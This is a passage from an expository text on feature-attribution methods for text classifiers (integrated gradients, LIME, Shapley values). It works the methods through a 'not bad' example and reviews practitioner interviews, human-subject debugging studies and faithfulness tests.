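*F* is the classifier's score, *x* the input, *x*′ the baseline and α the fraction of the way from baseline to input. The integral is the average gradient along the line with respect to one number in a word's embedding, and the factor in front of it is the change in that number from baseline to input. A word's score is the sum of these products over all the numbers in its embedding. If the tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, their scores have to be added too. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon et al., 2025) does this for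 "unmotivated", which is three tokens in its model.

For "not bad", the calculation needs the score for inputs in which the words are only partly present. Let *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, be the fractions of "not" and "bad" that are present. The simplest way to fill in the scores between the four known ones is bilinear interpolation:

F(a, b) = 0.5 − 0.2a − 0.4b + ab

This gives 0.5 for neither word, 0.3 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.9 for both. On the straight line from the empty text, *a* and *b* both equal α. The gradient for "not" is −0.2 + α, and its average from α = 0 to α = 1 is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. The gradient for "bad" is −0.4 + α, and its average is −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1. The 0.3 for "not" averages negative and positive effects, since more of the word lowers the score until α = 0.2 and raises it after that. At the end of the line the gradient for "not" is 0.8, which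 matches the result from deletion.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over many small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though their translation model needed between 100 and 1,000. Their formula takes the gradient at the end of each step, which would give the words in "not bad" scores of 0.35 and 0.15 with ten steps, and 0.305 and 0.105 with 100. Users can check whether they have taken enough steps without knowing the exact scores, because the scores should add up to the difference between the text's score and the baseline's, here 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With ten steps they add up to 0.5, so ten steps are too few.

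### The axioms

Adding up in this way is one of the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues use to justify the method. The axioms are conditions they think any good attribution method should meet. They rely on axioms because, they argue, it is hard to tell from experiments whether a strange explanation is the fault of the explanation method or of the model.

*Sensitivity* requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this, as the flat curve shows. A companion condition requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output. *Implementation invariance* requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same explanations, even if they are built differently. *Completeness* requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′), so a feature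 with a score of 0.3 contributes 0.3 to that difference. LIME's scores aren't guaranteed to add up to it. With equal weights, they happen to add up to 0.4 for "not bad", but with the weights in the table they add up to 1.0.

The axioms do not make integrated gradients the only acceptable method. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it was the only single-path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike, but later work found counterexamples. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the argument by adding axioms. One requires, for example, that scores stay the same when a temperature input is converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. They still think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, and say that the choice of axioms should depend on the application.

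Implementation invariance is also a weaker guarantee for text than it seems. "Every possible input" includes embeddings that correspond to no word, and the straight line consists almost entirely of those. Suppose a second classifier follows the formula 0.5 − 0.2*a* − 0.4*b* + *ab*³. It gives the same four scores as the first, so testing both on versions of "not bad" would not distinguish them. But the average gradient is now −0.2 + 0.25 = 0.05 for "not" and −0.4 + 0.75 = 0.35 for "bad". The order of the two words has reversed, and completeness still holds because the total is 0.4. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated gradients generally divides a product among its inputs in proportion to their powers. That may be reasonable for an engineer studying the network's mathematics, but a reader who wants to know how the classifier treats actual texts would see a difference that doesn't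 appear in the scores for any text.

### What counts as an empty text?

The choice of baseline matters as much to integrated gradients as the kernel does to LIME. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, with a baseline that sets every measurement to zero. If a patient's blood sugar were zero, it would get a score of zero because it matches the baseline, even though that value would be fatal.

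For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings as the baseline. They concede that this is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit for an unimportant word. They also recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the word scores can be read as shares of the text's score. The "not bad" classifier gives the empty text 0.5, which is sensible for a neutral text, but the word scores then account for only 0.4 of the 0.9. If the baseline scored 0.7 and the other three scores stayed the same, "not" would get 0.2 and "bad" would get 0, so a highlight would leave "bad" uncoloured.

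The main alternatives are the padding token, which extends short texts to a standard length, and the mask token, which marks a gap that some language models learn to fill during training. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask token, because the padding token's embedding is untrained and could happen to be close to those of some words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured a model's output on inputs that repeated a single special token. At a length of 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding, which also favours the mask. But the best baseline seems to depend on the model. Aghababaei and colleagues compared four baselines on a classifier that rates how strongly a text expresses a drive towards goals. The mask token did slightly worse than the others in tests that removed or kept the top-scoring words, and they chose zeros.

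Large language models that write text from left to right have no mask token, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that they have never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The paper's own model was trained with masks and doesn't have this problem. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that in large language models, gradients are very large on the part of the line near a zero baseline. These gradients dominate the total, so the scores mostly reflect how the model behaves on inputs unlike any text. The paper concludes that integrated gradients performs poorly for such models.

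Users also have to decide which output to explain. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists eight versions of integrated gradients for text, which combine two baselines, two numbers of steps, and either the probability or the raw output that the classifier converts into it. With two categories, the raw output is the logarithm of the odds. If the same interpolation applies to it, "not" gets 1.77 and "bad" gets 0.42, so "not" counts for about four times as much as "bad", compared with three times when explaining the probability.

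### Shapley values: averaging over orders

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces a third method, SHAP. It uses Shapley values, which game theorists developed to divide a joint gain among the members of a group. The idea is to start with the empty text, add the words one at a time, and credit each word with the resulting change in the score. Since the credit depends on the order in which the words are added, the method averages over all orders.

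"Not bad" has two. If "not" comes first, it changes the score from 0.5 to 0.3, a contribution of −0.2, and "bad" then raises it from 0.3 to 0.9, a contribution of 0.6. If "bad" comes first, it contributes 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and "not" contributes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The averages are (−0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.3 for "not" and (0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.1 for "bad". They add up to 0.4, as they do in every order. In general, for a text of *n* words,

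φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of words that does not contain word *i*, and |S| is the number of words in it. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The numbers add up to the model's output minus a starting value. Absent features get zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, the feature's number doesn't fall. Calculating Shapley values exactly involves every subset of the words, and a 20-word text has more than a million subsets, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample.

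One way to do this is to fit a linear formula as LIME does, but with a different kernel. For two words, Lundberg and Lee's kernel gives a weight of 0.5 to each single word and infinite weight to both the full text and the empty one, so the formula has to match those two exactly. LIME's default kernel almost ignores the empty text. This difference is the main reason one calculation gives "bad" 0.1 and the other 0.6. Lundberg and Lee's earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), noted that the kernel strongly affects how a model's non-linear effects are divided among features.

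Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on "not bad" only because the bilinear interpolation makes both methods divide the effect of the combination equally. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the methods differ. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and baselines of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while Shapley values give each input half. They call preferring one answer "somewhat subjective".

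The table below puts the results for "not bad" side by side, with a plain statement of what the number for "not" says.

| Calculation | "not" | "bad" | What the number for "not" says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word | 0.8 | 0.6 | Without "not", the score would be 0.8 lower. |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.3 | 0.1 | Versions with "not" score 0.3 higher on average than versions without it. |
| LIME, weights 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | In the sum that best matches the scores of nearby versions, "not" adds 0.6. |
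| Shapley values | 0.3 | 0.1 | Adding "not" raises the score by 0.3, averaged over the orders in which the words can arrive. |
| Integrated gradients, bilinear | 0.3 | 0.1 | As both words gradually appear together, "not" accounts for 0.3 of the rise of 0.4. |

Only the first of these statements describes a change someone could make to the text and then observe. Lay readers would probably assume that any of the methods gives them this kind of statement.

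### What the numbers leave out

All five rows give "bad" a positive number, so a display would colour it as evidence for a positive review. Yet this classifier gives "bad" alone a score of 0.1. "Not" reverses the effect of "bad", and single-word scores cannot show that. Suppose another classifier gives the empty text 0.5, "not" alone 0.8, "bad" alone 0.6 and both words 0.9. Here "bad" raises the score by 0.1 with or without "not". The Shapley values are also 0.3 and 0.1, and LIME gives the same numbers whatever the weights. A reader who saw only the coloured words could not tell a classifier that handles negation from one that always counts "bad" as mild praise.

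Aghababaei and colleagues found this problem in real sentences. In the phrase "are not lazy", most of their classifier's score went to "not". They used a grammar program to find words that belong together, added up those words' scores and coloured the whole phrase. For "not bad", this would produce a single block with a score of 0.4, which is easier to read and hides the misleading number for "bad". It still wouldn't show that one word reverses the other, since the second classifier would produce the same block.

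The scores also don't show why a word is predictive. If the town forum's classifier gave "Karim" a high score, the engineer would have to look at the training data to find the old abusive comments that led to it.

A word's score also doesn't show which pattern the classifier reacted to. "Karim" could get the same score from a classifier that reacts to this one name, to names common in a particular ethnic group, or to any name followed by "should". The comment's author might object to all three, but the second would give him grounds to complain of discrimination. Distinguishing between them requires testing other names and sentences, and LIME only removes words from the comment he wrote.

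## Who uses these explanations, and do they help to find faults?

In the organisations that researchers have asked, the main users of post-hoc explanations have been engineers and data scientists, who mostly use them to check and repair their own models. It is less clear how well the explanations help them do this. In experiments, people often notice a fault that shows up as an obviously irrelevant word or part of a picture, but they do much worse when the fault is subtle or when they haven't been told there might be one.

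### What organisations were doing by 2019

Bhatt and colleagues drew on two sets of interviews for their paper, which they presented in January 2020. For the first set, Fiddler Labs, which sells software for monitoring and explaining models, spoke to about 20 data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. Most struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs. One wondered whether 5 input features would do as well as 60. Others wanted to know how gradual changes in the incoming data would affect results, or needed evidence for the internal audits that models at financial institutions have to pass. One company also had to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another wanted to be able to answer complaints.

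The second set covered about 30 people at some 20 organisations, and dealt with how they had used explanations in practice. Feature attributions were by far the most common type, usually in the form of Shapley values, and nobody had deployed a global explanation. Engineers and researchers were the most common readers, followed by professionals such as loan officers and content moderators. The paper lists eight selected deployments:

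| Purpose of the model | Type of explanation | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
| Insurance risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
| Cash distribution | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Smile detection | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Sentiment of forum posts | Feature attribution | Quality-assurance engineers |
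| Access to Medicare | Counterfactual | Engineers |
| Objects in images | Adversarial perturbation | Quality-assurance engineers |

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that makes the model fail, and engineers use it to measure how easily someone could fool the model.

Engineers read the explanations in five of the eight cases, and professionals who work with the models' output read them in the other three. None of the explanations were for the borrowers, applicants or reviewers whom the models assessed. The ratio of five to three means little, because the researchers chose the examples. A shorter summary by Bhatt and colleagues lists only six of the cases, split three to three. The absence of affected people is a firmer finding, because the interviews as a whole showed the same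 thing.

Two of the eight models classified text. One rated forum posts as positive or negative, and its quality-assurance team wanted to know how small an edit could change a label. The team ranked the words of a misclassified post by their gradients, then altered them one after another, from the highest-ranked down, until the label changed. The engineers used the scores only to decide which words to alter first. They didn't have to read the scores as reasons for the label, and a bad ranking would just have made the search longer.

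The other was the model that flagged malicious reviews. The organisation behind it helps financial institutions explain their models, and it used integrated gradients to show hired moderators which word had most influenced the model. The paper's table lists completeness, the axiom about what the word scores add up to, as the criterion for judging these explanations. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom by design, so meeting the criterion doesn't show whether moderators understood the highlight or made better decisions with it. The paper reports no test of either.

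The same organisation calculated Shapley values for decisions on loans and cash distribution. Customer support staff could use them to answer questions, though Bhatt and colleagues write that end users did not yet see the explanations themselves. A customer might hear that "55% of the decision was decided by your age". The figure is age's share of the sum of all the Shapley values, ignoring plus and minus signs. For the "not bad" classifier from the previous section, the same method would give "75% of the decision was decided by the word 'not'", because the Shapley values were 0.3 for "not" and 0.1 for "bad". Few customers would guess that the percentage is based on averages over the orders in which the words could have been added.

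### Why organisations kept explanations to themselves

Most of the organisations judged an explanation by how well it matched the judgement of experts in the field. Explanations often didn't match, partly because models pick up spurious correlations, so some organisations had an expert check each one before a user could see it. Engineers valued these mismatches, because a highlight that no expert would agree with may be the first sign of a fault. On the town forum, the highlighted name "Karim" would help the engineer but would be embarrassing in a letter to the comment's author. But if experts only approve explanations they agree with, users will see mostly plausible ones, and strange but accurate explanations of a bad model will stay inside the company.

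Speed was another obstacle. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation took too long. When the insurer let it run, many of the influential customers were extreme cases who influenced everybody's premium, so an individual driver would have learned very little from them. Delay matters less when a comment is removed, because its author can wait a minute for a reason.

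Three organisations raised privacy concerns, because explanations can reveal information about the model or its data. Many organisations were unclear about what they wanted explanations for. One research scientist said that senior managers had strongly recommended and marketed explainability, and that in some places it had become a formality.

The sample was not representative of companies that use text classifiers. Most of the organisations in the second set belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI and employed some of the researchers. About half were universities or other non-profits, and some interviewees were professors describing their consulting work. The Partnership's members are probably more willing than the average company to explain their models to outsiders, so companies in general may have done so even less often in 2019 than those in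 the sample. Practice may also have changed since then, because the interviews took place before the Digital Services Act applied and before the Court of Justice clarified the GDPR's duty to explain.

In its summary, the Partnership on AI writes that explainable AI currently "best serves as an internal resource for engineers and developers". The interviews show only that engineers were the main readers of explanations. An experiment is needed to test whether the explanations serve them well.

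### What practitioners have reported since

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, looked at language systems specifically. Between December 2023 and September 2024 they interviewed 15 people, about two thirds from industry and the rest from universities. The interviewees had worked on detecting hate speech, signs of depression or misinformation, and on matching CVs to jobs. Eight had used SHAP, seven LIME, and six gradient methods such as integrated gradients. Eleven of the 15 said these methods were not sufficient for their goals.

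The 15 interviewees' motives look quite different from those in the earlier interviews. The paper sorts them into justifying, controlling, improving and discovering, and 13 interviewees had a motive under justification. Most of these motives concerned trust in the model or a better understanding of its outputs. The paper's table lists debugging for only four people, but three more appear in the text as having used explanations to debug translation or legal systems.

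The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Bhatt and colleagues mainly asked who received explanations, and Dhaini and colleagues asked why people wanted them. A data scientist may run LIME to be able to tell a client that the model is sound, yet be the only person who reads the result. One interviewee at a consultancy said that doctors and patients feared models whose outputs weren't explained, and spoke of wanting to "reassure the clients". A merely plausible explanation could reassure them as well as a faithful one, and perhaps better. But the interviewees wanted more than reassurance, and put faithfulness and simplicity at the top of their requirements.

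The study's 15 participants all developed, studied or oversaw models, and none were people subject to a classifier's decisions. The researchers had approached 94 experts, of whom 14 agreed to take part, and a referral added one more. Some participants reported that explanations which made sense to them were unclear to clients or project partners. Conversely, an engineer without medical training could make little sense of the words a model had picked out in a medical text.

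Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a similar mixture of aims in a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, who each described a recent project. Respondents could give several answers: 20 wanted to increase trust, 20 to understand patterns in their data, and 18 to debug a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. Feature attributions were again the most popular type of explanation, used by 24 respondents. The survey was not limited to text.

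These respondents were more satisfied than those of Dhaini and colleagues, since 26 of the 34 said that explanations had helped them at least moderately. But an explanation can be helpful without being sufficient, and Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that satisfied users may have been more inclined to answer. The other replies are also a reason for caution about what "helped" means. Fifteen respondents didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. As reasons for choosing a method, 18 cited ease of implementation or good documentation, while 10 cited rigorous research behind it. Fifteen had trouble explaining the results to end users, and only four had run a user study, although 20 had trust as an aim.

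Better instructions to developers may not solve this. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), 194 participants in a graduate course designed explanations for a medical device that used machine learning, with nurses and patients among the intended readers. Most of the designs would have been impossible for those readers to understand. Enforcing a policy on explanations improved compliance somewhat but did little for quality. Specialists in user experience would presumably do better than students, but according to the paper, few practitioners work on explanations for end users. This is a problem for laws that demand clear explanations, because developers can follow the rule and still write explanations that don't help the reader.

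Professional readers can also have mixed preferences between displays. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), ten experts reviewed LIME and SHAP explanations of a model that detects technical debt, meaning shortcuts in software design that cause extra work later. LIME's average rating was higher for conveying causality (4.10 against 3.10), while SHAP's was slightly higher for informativeness (3.50 against 3.30). One expert thought the SHAP plot would confuse people without expertise in machine learning, but found that SHAP's highlighted text gave better insight than LIME's. Such ratings are useful for designing a display, but they can't show which method identifies causes correctly, because the experts had no independent way to see what had caused the output.

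The interview studies also leave out products that the public uses directly, such as AI-text detectors, some of which colour sentences in a pasted essay. More lay people may therefore see highlights than the interviews suggest. These highlights are not necessarily explanations in the sense used here, because a sentence may be coloured for receiving a high score of its own.

### Finding a fault with LIME

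Highlights revealed a fault that people had missed in the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting". According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had published classifiers trained on the same posts without realising that they would fail elsewhere. In an earlier experiment by another group, participants looked through many of a classifier's mistakes on this data without noticing the serious problems. LIME's coloured words made the problem plain. They also showed that removing the headers, the obvious repair, was not enough, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

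Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether people without machine learning expertise could use such highlights. Of the two classifiers compared earlier, the one trained on cleaned data did worse on newsgroup posts but better on new web pages about religion. Each participant saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with up to six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The study had four variants with 100 participants each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that deletes the most influential words one by one until the label changes. The researchers picked the posts either at random or with an algorithm that selects posts to cover as many important words as possible.

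Participants did well in all four variants, so seeing the words helped them even without LIME's formula. They did better with LIME than with the simpler method, and much better when the picking algorithm chose which posts they saw. Their task was easier than a developer's, however, because they knew that one of two classifiers was better. A developer usually has only one model and no cleaner version to compare it with.

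In the second experiment, participants repaired the original classifier. Ten people each looked at ten posts with up to ten coloured words and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained it separately for each person, which gave ten classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of these, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which gave 250 classifiers after three rounds. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. With the picking algorithm, each chain of three participants removed about 200 words in total, and at least half of the participants had chosen 174 of these.

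Accuracy on the religious web pages rose clearly, although the participants did not know that those pages existed. This is strong evidence that lay people can recognise irrelevant words and that removing them helps. It is weaker evidence that LIME's scores are useful, because every participant worked with LIME explanations. A control group given a plain list of the most frequent words might also have removed "Posting" and "Host".

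In the third experiment, which used photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky on snow and one for a wolf without it. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. The researchers then showed the same pictures with LIME explanations, which left only the influential parts visible. After that, 3 students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

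The change is large, but the students were answering the same questions about the same ten pictures for a second time, and no group took a second look without explanations, so some students might have thought of snow anyway. In all three experiments, the researchers also knew what the fault was, and it involved something that a person familiar with the subject could see did not belong.

### When people look at the predictions instead

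In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested a wider range of faults. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs with the model's predictions and an attribution map, in which brighter areas had counted for more. The maps came from integrated gradients, the plain gradient, or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. The testers rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

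Some testers saw a sound model, and others saw one with a fault. In one faulty model, the background predicted the breed. Another had learned from wrongly labelled pictures, and a third had lost the weights in its top layer. A further test used breeds that were not in the model's training data. The sound model got a median rating of 4 with the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and 3 with integrated gradients. The model trained on wrong labels got 2 with SmoothGrad and 1 with the other two methods. Testers also rejected the model with lost weights and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds. In all three cases, they said they had judged the model by its predictions, which were visibly wrong, and had paid little attention to the maps.

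The model that relied on backgrounds is the most interesting case, because such a model can predict correctly for a bad reason. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3. A majority of the testers noticed that the maps did not highlight the part they expected, yet some recommended the model anyway, and as a group they rejected it less firmly than they rejected the others. The maps therefore had an effect, but a smaller one than plain mistakes had. In a separate test of 15 attribution methods, including LIME, Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that the maps put weight on such backgrounds. People can therefore see a roughly accurate explanation and still not act on it.

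The maps gave people little evidence that training data was wrongly labelled. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps for the same pictures from a model trained on correct labels and one trained on wrong labels, and the maps looked much alike, so the problem lay in the explanations rather than their readers. One limit of the study is that many people can recognise a dog's breed and so could check the predictions themselves. The researchers point out that testers might rely more on the maps in a subject they don't know.

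### Three tests on text

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested text highlights more directly. Their classifiers, small neural networks that look for short sequences of words, sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative, and abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics. The study compared seven explanation methods, including LIME, with two that picked words or phrases at random. The researchers hired 367 crowdworkers for the reviews and recruited 121 graduates and postgraduate students in relevant subjects for the abstracts.

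The participants had three tasks. In the first, they saw two copies of a text that a good classifier and a poor one had given the same label. Each copy was highlighted according to one of the classifiers, and participants chose the more reasonable classifier. In the second, they saw only the three words or phrases that counted most for the predicted category and guessed the category. The third task used predictions the classifier was unsure about. Participants saw its probabilities and the top three pieces of evidence for and against the predicted label, but not the text, and guessed the true category.

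The method gained 1 point for a confident right answer and 0.5 for a hesitant one, and lost the same amounts for wrong answers. "No preference", an option in the first two tasks, scored 0. In the second task, the right answer was the classifier's label, even when that label was wrong. For each task and dataset, the researchers used 100 texts, half of which the classifiers had misclassified.

| Task | LIME, reviews | Random words, reviews | LIME, abstracts | Random words, abstracts |
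|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better classifier | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Guess the predicted category | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Guess the true category of an uncertain case | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

Picking the better classifier is the task closest to debugging, and LIME was almost useless for it. No other method did well either. On reviews, the best average was 0.07, which was not significantly different from the score for random highlights, and the crowdworkers hardly agreed with one another. On abstracts, the best average was 0.12, from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network to the words. LRP reached 0.24 where both classifiers were right. Participants were also influenced by features that have little to do with the classifier's quality. They tended to prefer the explanation with more highlighted text, and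 some marked a method down for odd fragments, such as a phrase that ran across a full stop.

The poor classifiers here had different faults from the one in the newsgroup experiment, which may help explain why the results seem to conflict. The poor review classifier had stopped training too early, and the poor abstract classifier had seen only a narrow part of each subject, such as only papers on language processing for computer science. Such models may well react to sensible words but weigh them badly, whereas "Posting" looks absurd as evidence of atheism. Participants in the newsgroup experiment also saw several posts before they decided, while each question here showed a single text. Highlights seem to expose a bad model only if its fault is visible in a list of words.

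LIME had the highest average score for showing people which category the classifier had chosen, but its lead was large only on abstracts, where the next best method scored 0.53. On reviews, two other methods came close, at 0.65 and 0.64. LIME did almost as well when the classifier was wrong as when it was right. It scored 0.74 for correct labels and 0.64 for incorrect ones on reviews, and 0.75 and 0.64 on abstracts. This would help an engineer, because the words LIME highlights point to what led the classifier to its mistake, but a moderator who saw only those words would have little chance of noticing the mistake.

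In the uncertain cases, participants were mostly right where the classifier was right and wrong where it was wrong, whichever method they saw. With LIME on reviews, the averages were 0.50 where the classifier was right and −0.45 where it was wrong. With random words they were 0.53 and −0.43, so the explanations added nothing to the displayed probabilities. LRP did somewhat better on abstracts, with an average of 0.17 when it highlighted phrases. In one case the classifier leaned towards physics, and the phrases given as support included "derive policy gradients". This helped one participant, who recognised the language of computer science, saw that it did not support the label, and confidently gave the correct answer. A real moderator can read the whole text, which ought to make errors easier to catch.

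### Faults that nobody suspected

Engineers often don't know whether a model has a fault, or what it might be. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. One group was told that the model might rely on a spurious signal, and the other was not. Participants then rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as in the 2020 study. Some saw only predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or the training pictures that had most influenced the result. TCAV measures how far an output depends on a concept the user has defined in advance.

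Participants who did not know about the possible signal gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions. The median fell to 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, but a 3 is not a rejection, and the researchers conclude that none of the methods was effective for this group. Knowing about the possible signal helped only the participants who used TCAV, whose median fell to 2. The median stayed at 3 for those who knew and saw SmoothGrad maps.

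The same problem arises with text, and highlights have a further drawback because they can only colour words that are present. Suppose the name "Karim" occurs in one of every 500 comments on the town forum. An engineer who checks the explanations of 20 random comments has about a 4% chance of seeing the name. The picking algorithm of Ribeiro and colleagues might not help much, because it favours words that matter in many texts. If the engineer already suspects that names are a problem, she can collect and check comments that contain them. For images, Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise choosing inputs that contain the suspected signal and explaining the category it is supposed to predict.

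*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is less negative. It suggests in its subtitle that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and it proposes a measure for comparing types of explanation on this task. A method could score well on this measure even if people who see its explanations still miss the fault, so the two papers may both be right. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warned that the usefulness of explanations for debugging is hard to measure and that results from current tests may not carry over to real settings. It proposes a shared collection of deliberately faulty models and misleading datasets. This would make results easier to compare, but it would include only faults that somebody had already thought of.

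Explanations can also raise false alarms. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues added a small text tag to pictures and compared models that had learned to rely on it with models that had not. They measured how closely each attribution map resembled one that highlighted only the tag, with values above 0.75 meaning a close resemblance. For integrated gradients on dog pictures, the average was 0.79 if the model relied on the tag and 0.77 if it did not, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not conclude that the model was using it. The gap between the averages was wider for hand X-rays (0.67 and 0.46) and small again for knee X-rays (0.47 and 0.41). These figures are for images. For text, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* found that a method's reliability depends on the task and on the kind of spurious signal.

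## Do the scores show what the classifier actually used?

Sometimes they do, but nobody can tell from the scores alone. In experiments where researchers knew which words a classifier depended on, one method found almost all of those words in one type of network and missed about half of them in another. Researchers don't know which words a classifier in real use depends on, so they use indirect tests, which often produce different rankings of the methods.

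### What faithfulness requires

It is hard to say what the "reasoning" of a neural network is, so researchers test for properties they expect a faithful explanation to have. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind these tests.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. The assumption is doubtful, since two people can add up a column of figures in different orders and always get the same total.

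The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If someone corrected a typo in a comment and the score stayed the same, an explanation that changed completely would be suspect. Such tests are hard to apply to text because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, cannot change by a tiny amount.

Highlights depend on the linearity assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. The "not bad" classifier violates this assumption because the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" is there. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumption, but the usual tests of highlights rely on it.

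Since the assumptions rarely hold in full, it is easy to find a case where any given method fails. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep publishing such counterexamples, each of which proves only that a method is not faithful everywhere. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. Such measurements help an engineer decide where to use a method, but someone whose comment was removed needs to know whether the one explanation they received is right.

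### Removing the highlighted words

If the coloured words really produced the score, deleting them should lower it a lot, and keeping only them should hardly change it. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, credits two widely used measures of this to DeYoung and colleagues:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top words alone)

Here *f* is the classifier's score for the category it predicted. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency count as signs of faithfulness.

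The "not bad" classifier gives the whole phrase 0.9, "not" alone 0.3 and "bad" alone 0.1. Highlighting only "not" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Highlighting only "bad" gives 0.6 and 0.8, which is worse on both measures because lower sufficiency is better. Every calculation in the earlier table ranks "not" first, so they would all get the same result here, even though their scores for "not" range from 0.3 to 0.8. The test checks which words rank highest, but not whether their scores are right.

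The comprehensiveness test also favours methods that work the way it does. Deleting each word in turn and choosing the one that lowers the classifier's score most always gives the highest possible comprehensiveness for a single word. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar problem with a test that checks whether the attribution scores add up to the change in output. Methods that satisfy the completeness axiom, such as integrated gradients, pass that test automatically.

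Deletion also leaves broken sentences, as in LIME's altered copies. If a comment's score falls when "watch his back" is deleted, the words may have mattered, or the classifier may be reacting to the broken sentence. Researchers still use the test. For instance, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses it to evaluate LIME and a form of SHAP on large language models, removing or keeping the top 10% to 50% of tokens.

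"Soft" versions of the two measures are meant to reduce this problem. They blank out parts of the text's embeddings at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores, instead of deleting the top words outright. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method whose scores are high on average keeps more words in the sufficiency test, which improves its result whether or not it chose the right words. When they used the language model Llama to classify film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a result of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 and got 0.089 (higher is better).

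Huang and Chan therefore rescaled every method's scores so that the same share of words would remain. They ran the corrected tests on Llama (8 billion weights) and Mistral (7 billion), with three classification tasks and two writing tasks. Averaged over the tasks, every method beat random scores on sufficiency, but several did not on comprehensiveness. For short film reviews, random scores beat integrated gradients in both models, by 0.312 to 0.304 in one and 0.466 to 0.435 in the other. Integrated gradients might have done better with more steps, since Huang and Chan used 16 and its designers recommend at least 20.

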